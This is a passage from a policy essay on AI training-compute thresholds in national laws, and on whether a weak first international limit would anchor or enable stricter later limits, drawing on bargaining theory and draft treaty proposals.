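The same thing could happen to the blocs if their cap were a compute threshold. B could ask for a looser number because the old one now covers ordinary models, and A could ask for a stricter one because dangerous models now fall below it. Each could honestly say it only wanted to keep the original agreement. The old number would be a poor guide to what either bloc was entitled to, and might appeal to them mainly because it was the only thing they didn't have to reinterpret.

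The calculation leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. The LawAI article cites estimates that current techniques can improve a model's abilities as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Users can also get better answers by using more compute when they run the model, and a training threshold doesn't count that compute. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that changes in technique could quickly make training compute a poor proxy for risk.

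### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might have. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the true number was higher by December 2026. Many of the estimates are uncertain because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. When Epoch AI estimated compute from a model's test scores, it was typically off by a factor of about 2.2, enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

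Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. If the threshold were raised to that level, the other 23 would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk. They include Mistral Large and Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, which helps explain France's position.

Kumar and Manning estimate that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's median projection for 10²⁶ was about 30 notable models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 range from about 10 to about 80 models, depending mainly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leaders. No known model had reached 10²⁶ in 2023, but even on the lowest projection that threshold would apply to dozens by the end of the decade.

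Lawmakers could avoid some of this drift by agreeing on a relative threshold instead of a fixed one, such as covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, only 11 notable models released in 2030 would meet that test, and the number would grow by about 11% a year. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload fairly steady, but it would stop covering older and smaller models even if they had become dangerous.

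Another option is to count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms roughly as economists adjust prices for inflation. This would track capabilities more closely, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate it, so two governments that adopted the rule could still disagree about the result.

### Why the same numbers keep returning

Seven of the eight entries in the table use 10²⁶, but they are not seven independent decisions. Two are versions of the same New York act, two are bills by the same Californian senator, and two come from the same US administration.

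No drafter started from 10²⁶ and settled on a nearby number such as 7 × 10²⁵ or 2 × 10²⁶, as an anchored drafter might have. Exact repetition fits a focal point or loss aversion better, as it did with the bank loans whose spread stayed the same. The European choice also fits anchoring poorly, since the negotiators adopted a limit ten times stricter a few weeks after the American number appeared. They may not have given the American number much thought, or their interest in covering existing models may have outweighed its influence.

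Powers of ten seem to act as focal points, much as round numbers do in treaties. The Commission moved from 10²² to 10²³, and the industry paper proposed a move from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. When the obvious next step is a factor of ten, no modest revision stands out, so a government that thinks the old number is slightly wrong may leave it alone. Drafters can still choose a number in between. SB 1047, for example, used 3 × 10²⁵ to decide when fine-tuning turned a model into a new one.

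Some of the copying was deliberate. Hochul presented New York's act as building on California's to create a common benchmark, and the switch from a $100 million cost to $500 million in revenue is hard to explain otherwise. Companies that operate in both states save money if both laws cover the same models and developers. This gives a state that legislates second a good reason to adopt the first number even if it would have preferred a different one. The reason grows stronger each time another government adopts that number, because anyone who departs from it makes the rules less uniform.

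Shared technical advice could have produced the same pattern without any influence from the earlier laws. Researchers and AI companies had discussed thresholds before the first one became law, and some had proposed 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ to cover only models more advanced than those in use. If the same experts advised federal and California officials, both groups would tend to hear the same number.

The original reason for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ operations was that no existing model had used that much training compute. This explains the later laws less well, because Grok-3 passed the threshold in February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53. The same reasoning in September 2025 would have led to a higher threshold, perhaps 10²⁷. The law kept 10²⁶ anyway, as we would expect if the number itself had become the standard. However, California's legislators may simply have wanted to cover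 the best models already on the market, and 10²⁶ happened to be about right for that. They also had the revenue test to spare smaller companies, so they had less need to adjust the compute threshold.

Lobbying probably explains the direction of change better than the exact numbers. Google (2023) told EU negotiators in October 2023 that compute, training data and user numbers were all unsuitable criteria. It lost that argument, and by 2025 the industry paper accepted compute as an imperfect measure for the time being and asked for a higher threshold. An initial limit can in this way move opponents from asking for no threshold to asking for a higher one. But two documents from a large industry can't establish a trend, and the second does not name the company or group that wrote it.

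Separating these explanations would require drafting records. If an early Californian draft contained several candidate thresholds, with notes on which models each would cover, that would suggest technical advice had more influence. If 10²⁶ was in the first draft and nobody asked about it, the earlier American number probably explains the choice. A threshold chosen by a government that didn't know the American one would be even better evidence, but by 2024 such a government would have been hard to find.

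So far, none of the governments in the table has replaced an enacted threshold with a stricter one. The rules have tightened only because training runs have grown, which puts more models over the same threshold. That may suit a government that wants broader rules but doesn't have the votes for them. It also leads companies that were not affected at first to push back, and in Europe this has led to a campaign to loosen the limit.

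## The arguments over what a first international AI limit would do to later ambition

As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any international limit on AI training. Several leaders are pressing for an agreement within about a year, so negotiators may soon have to choose between accepting a weak limit and holding out for a strong one.

### Where the international talks stand

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable prohibitions by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so.

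On 9 November 2026 a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France had organised. In its official text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training. The text sets no common risk limit but refers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each government can choose its own.

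The Dutch list of signatories includes nine governments, among them France, Britain, Japan and Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six and reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they start with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea.

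Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the compact's core principle, that humans must always keep control of AI, and four guardrails covering control, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use, none of which contains a number. Before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards, which will be a first offer that other governments can ignore.

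Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British effort needs the United States and China on board. In September President Donald Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals whose main compute thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil) to 10²⁵ FLOP (the campaign group PauseAI). They note that national laws set a precedent for using compute thresholds, but that the treaty proposals are generally stricter than those laws.

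The most detailed draft among these proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the upper limit. The researchers call their numbers a best guess. They chose a limit 100 times stricter than the American threshold of 10²⁶ two years after that threshold appeared, so the American number evidently does not anchor everyone, although the researchers, unlike treaty negotiators, did not need any government's consent.

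### The case that a weak limit would hold back later demands

Suppose the United States and China agree on a first limit of 10²⁸ FLOP per training run. If past growth has continued, the limit is about five times the compute used in the largest run so far, so it doesn't stop anyone.

An opponent of this deal could argue that later negotiators would start from 10²⁸, and that a delegate who asked for 10²⁷ would feel bold. Asking for 10²⁴ would mean seeking a limit 10,000 times stricter than the one both governments had just accepted. Developers would plan around 10²⁸ and see any cut as a loss, and a company training just below it could tell critics that it was complying with the treaty.

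The lost time might also be impossible to recover. Scher and colleagues warn that while governments wait, AI chips will spread and states may build secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as further training.

Parts of this case have been published. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Scher and colleagues recommend a cautious threshold because one that is too loose could do enormous harm. Both objections concern what a weak agreement would allow. The further claim, that a weak number would pull later numbers towards it, is an inference from research on other kinds of negotiation.

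That research suggests a first limit would exert some pull on later ones, but the size of the pull depends on whether negotiators think in FLOP or in powers of ten. Interest spreads on new bank loans moved about a fifth of the way towards the borrower's previous spread. Suppose the two governments would have chosen 10²⁵ FLOP if they had never agreed on 10²⁸. Moving a fifth of the way towards 10²⁸ in FLOP would give a limit of about 2 × 10²⁷, which is 200 times looser than 10²⁵. Moving a fifth of the way in powers of ten would give about 4 × 10²⁵, which is only four times looser. Lawmakers have mostly chosen powers of ten, which makes the smaller effect more plausible, but nobody has measured anchoring in a negotiation over compute thresholds.

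Agreeing to a number may increase its influence, as it did for Bartling and Schmidt's sellers. Supporters of a first limit can reply that when competition had forced sellers to accept a low price, they later asked for much more, as Japan did after accepting an inferior naval ratio. A government that reluctantly agreed to a limit of 10²⁸ might also return with a larger demand.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that everything below the limit would look accepted. Berlin consumers in an experiment cared less about workers' pay while a minimum wage was in force, and a damage cap of $1 million raised plaintiffs' expectations. But the consumers' concern returned after the experimenters abolished the minimum, and without a treaty, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would be just as legal as one of 10²⁷. A loose cap is also less likely to become a target for AI developers than a loose price cap is for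 petrol stations, because developers are already increasing their training compute as fast as they can afford to.

### The case that a first limit would become a baseline

Once a first limit on AI training exists, campaigners only have to argue about how strict it should be, not whether to have one. A first agreement also gives inspectors a reason to collect data and governments a regular occasion to meet. People who have had some protection may come to see it as a right and resist losing it, even if they never asked for it.

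Scher and colleagues hold part of this view. They describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations and tracking AI chips. The United States and China would then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate a ban. The researchers think earlier arms control agreements came about in a similar way. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, also suggest that nonbinding agreements could prepare for binding ones. These arguments rest on trust and political will, so the idea that a first AI limit would create a sense of entitlement is again an inference.

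The Zurich minimum wage is the best evidence that a first limit becomes a baseline, since many workers still demanded more after the minimum was removed. However, those workers had received higher pay, whereas a limit of 10²⁸ would at first give the public nothing to get used to. A supporter could answer that this would change quickly. If the largest training runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, they will reach 10²⁸ in about a year, and the limit will start to constrain developers without any new negotiation. But developers would then have a reason to lobby for a looser limit, as they have done in Europe, and the baseline might not survive.

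Unlike the Zurich workers, the public also can't refuse a worse deal. A government can refuse on the public's behalf to loosen a treaty, but only if the treaty requires that government's consent to the change.

NATO's yearly spending figures helped turn a weak pledge into a baseline for later demands. The Paris Call's signatories have agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, which could allow similar comparisons. Without a common limit, though, those findings couldn't show whether anyone had fallen short of it. The war in Ukraine also makes the NATO case weaker evidence than it looks.

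The path that Scher and colleagues describe starts with disclosure, which avoids the danger of setting a loose cap first. It would still need a threshold for which training runs to report, and later rules could reuse that number. Biden's 10²⁶ figure began as a reporting threshold, and states then reused it in laws that impose different duties.

### The case that interests, incidents and the fallback matter more

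On this view, governments will tighten a limit when they are frightened enough or when tightening it is cheap enough, whatever number they chose before. Nuclear ceilings fell after the Cold War ended, and governments banned CFCs after scientists linked them to the ozone hole. AI changes faster than either technology did, so by 2029 negotiators might learn little from a number set in 2027.

Mikhail Troitskiy makes a similar argument about arms control, finding that disputes over principles are usually harder to settle than disputes over numbers. Applying his argument to compute is an inference. Chatham House emphasises participation by the United States and China, which fits the view that interests come first but doesn't rule out that the number matters too. Scher and colleagues also think the main obstacle is political, and they expect leaders to act once they understand how large the risks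 are.

In the historical evidence for this position, interests and old numbers changed together, so their effects are hard to separate. Experiments can separate them. De Haan and Linde's random number changed prices although it was unrelated to anyone's interests, and Bartling and Schmidt found an effect of the old contract when the fallbacks were identical. Someone who thinks interests dominate can accept both results and point out that they left plenty of room for other influences. Neither experiment involved stakes like those of a government that fears losing a war or a major industry.

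Incidents can prompt governments to act even when there is no earlier limit. After a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. However, a government that wants an international rule quickly may turn to one that already exists. Schelling's argument about deadlines implies that a complete text has an advantage when there is little time to write another. An incident could therefore increase the influence of an old limit, or of a stricter draft already prepared.

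The fallback is the strongest part of this case, but it isn't entirely separate from the first number, because that number becomes the fallback if the treaty continues.

### Whether the old limit continues or lapses

The example of the two blocs shows how much this choice matters. Compared with no cap, a cap of *c* gives B a benefit of *c* − 40 and A a benefit of 1.5 × (100 − *c*). Suppose that when the fallback is no cap, they settle at 70, halfway between 40 and 100. B then gets a benefit of 30 and A gets 45.

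If A and B first agree on a cap of 100, and it stays in force when later talks fail, B can keep a benefit of 60 by refusing every change. It has no reason to accept a cap of 70 unless A offers something in return. If the first cap expires instead, B gets nothing when talks fail, so it will accept 70.

Now suppose the first cap is 55. If it continues, A keeps a benefit of 67.5 and has no reason to loosen the cap. If it lapses, the blocs return to 70.

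| First cap | It continues and nobody offers compensation | It lapses and the blocs agree again | It lapses and talks fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 70 | No cap |
| 55 | 55 | 70 | No cap |

A bloc that favors strict limits should therefore want a weak first cap to lapse and a strict one to continue. In this example, A risks nothing by letting the cap of 100 lapse, because that cap was worth no more to A than no cap. A real government would risk more, since inspections and reporting could end along with the limit.

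If anchoring pulled the new cap a fifth of the way back toward the expired cap of 100, the blocs would settle on 76 instead of 70. That 6-unit pull is much smaller than the 24 units between 76 and the 100 they would have kept if the treaty had continued. The comparison depends on invented payoffs, but it shows why an expiry clause could matter more than anchoring.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. The United States and China would initially form its governing council, and if they could not agree on a change, the existing rule would stand. The researchers want this to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. That makes sense for a strict limit of 10²⁴, but the same arrangement would protect a weak limit of 10²⁸ just as well.

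Even a strict threshold could become too loose if it stayed fixed. The draft treaty cites research in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. Over the three years between the treaty's planned review conferences, it would fall by a factor of 27, so a threshold of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 3.7 × 10²² to cover the same capability. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms to slow this decline, and a technical body could adjust the thresholds unless the United States or China vetoed its decision.

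A right to withdraw weakens any promise that a limit will continue, because a member can threaten to leave. The draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If other members could enforce that condition, leaving would be much worse for the state than returning to a world with no limit.

The predictions in the table come from bargaining theory, and there is little evidence from real limits. The European threshold has stayed at 10²⁵, and France and Germany have been unable to replace it alone. New START and the interwar naval limits lapsed without a replacement, so the risk in the last column is real. None of these cases shows that an expiry clause produced a stricter agreement.

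### Naming the next number or calling the first one provisional

A treaty could stay in force and still tighten if it set its next limit in advance. For example, the blocs' cap could start at 100 and fall to 80 after five years unless both agreed to stop the reduction. A could then keep the reduction by refusing to reopen the treaty. B would see this during the first talks and might demand compensation or a looser starting cap, so the clause would move some of the dispute to those talks without removing it.

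Naming the next number could also reassure B that A will stop there, which addresses Schelling's worry that one concession invites another. But if the treaty names 10²⁶ as the final step, campaigners may find it harder to ask for 10²⁴ later.

A more modest option is to schedule a discussion of the next limit, as the Copenhagen climate text did for 1.5°C. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, recommend a broad AI convention that lists possible later agreements and sets timetables for negotiating them. The climate example offers some support, though the scheduled review was not the only reason 1.5°C succeeded. Support for an automatic reduction comes mainly from reasoning.

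Calling a limit provisional would probably do little to stop it from anchoring later proposals. In De Haan and Linde's study, a random number influenced people even though they knew it was random. The US Commerce Department also kept Biden's interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its own proposed rule.

The label might do more to prevent a sense of entitlement. If a treaty describes 10²⁸ as a temporary guess, a developer has less reason to complain that a later cut breaks a promise. This is an inference, since neither example includes a measure of entitlement. The label also does not change who can block a revision, so a provisional limit with no expiry date could last as long as one that the parties call permanent.

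### A prohibition, a level or a principle

Schelling's distinction between none and some favours prohibitions, and the long life of the zero limit on medium-range missiles offers some support. But an equivalent of zero is harder to find for AI. Scher and colleagues would prohibit superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could not safely wait to see whether a model met that definition, so the draft enforces the prohibition through compute thresholds, which are meant to stop developers earlier but are set at a level above zero.

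Some prohibitions on conduct might be easier to check. In the first stage of one possible path, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. But it can be hard to prove who carried out an attack and whether they used AI. The Prime Minister's Office could say only that the speed and nature of the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested AI tools had enabled it.

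A stated principle can help governments move away from an old number. It did so in Europe's second sulphur agreement, where negotiators could work from maps of the damage. But the Manchester Compact's principle of human control does not yet provide a way to calculate a limit.

Tests of models might fill that gap. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds. But Scholefield and colleagues report that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that a model can pass a test for a dangerous capability without being dangerous in practice. Two governments could therefore agree on a principle and still dispute the number that follows from it. The sulphur case supports using a principle, but there is no direct evidence yet on whether one would work as well for AI.

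### One issue or many

Experiments provide some support for negotiating over several issues, because first offers had less effect on average when negotiations covered more than one issue. However, those studies did not cover inherited limits.

A second issue could also give bloc A something to trade for a stricter cap, such as access to technology or markets. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua. Governments could offer access to such pools to countries that accept stricter limits, though connecting the pools to limits is an inference.

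Adding issues can make an agreement harder to finish, and Maas and Villalobos acknowledge that a convention could become too broad. But states may also object to what an agreement leaves out. The United States rejected the old New START limits partly because they did not cover China or many of Russia's weapons. A treaty that limits only training compute could face the same objection if developers find other ways to make models more capable.
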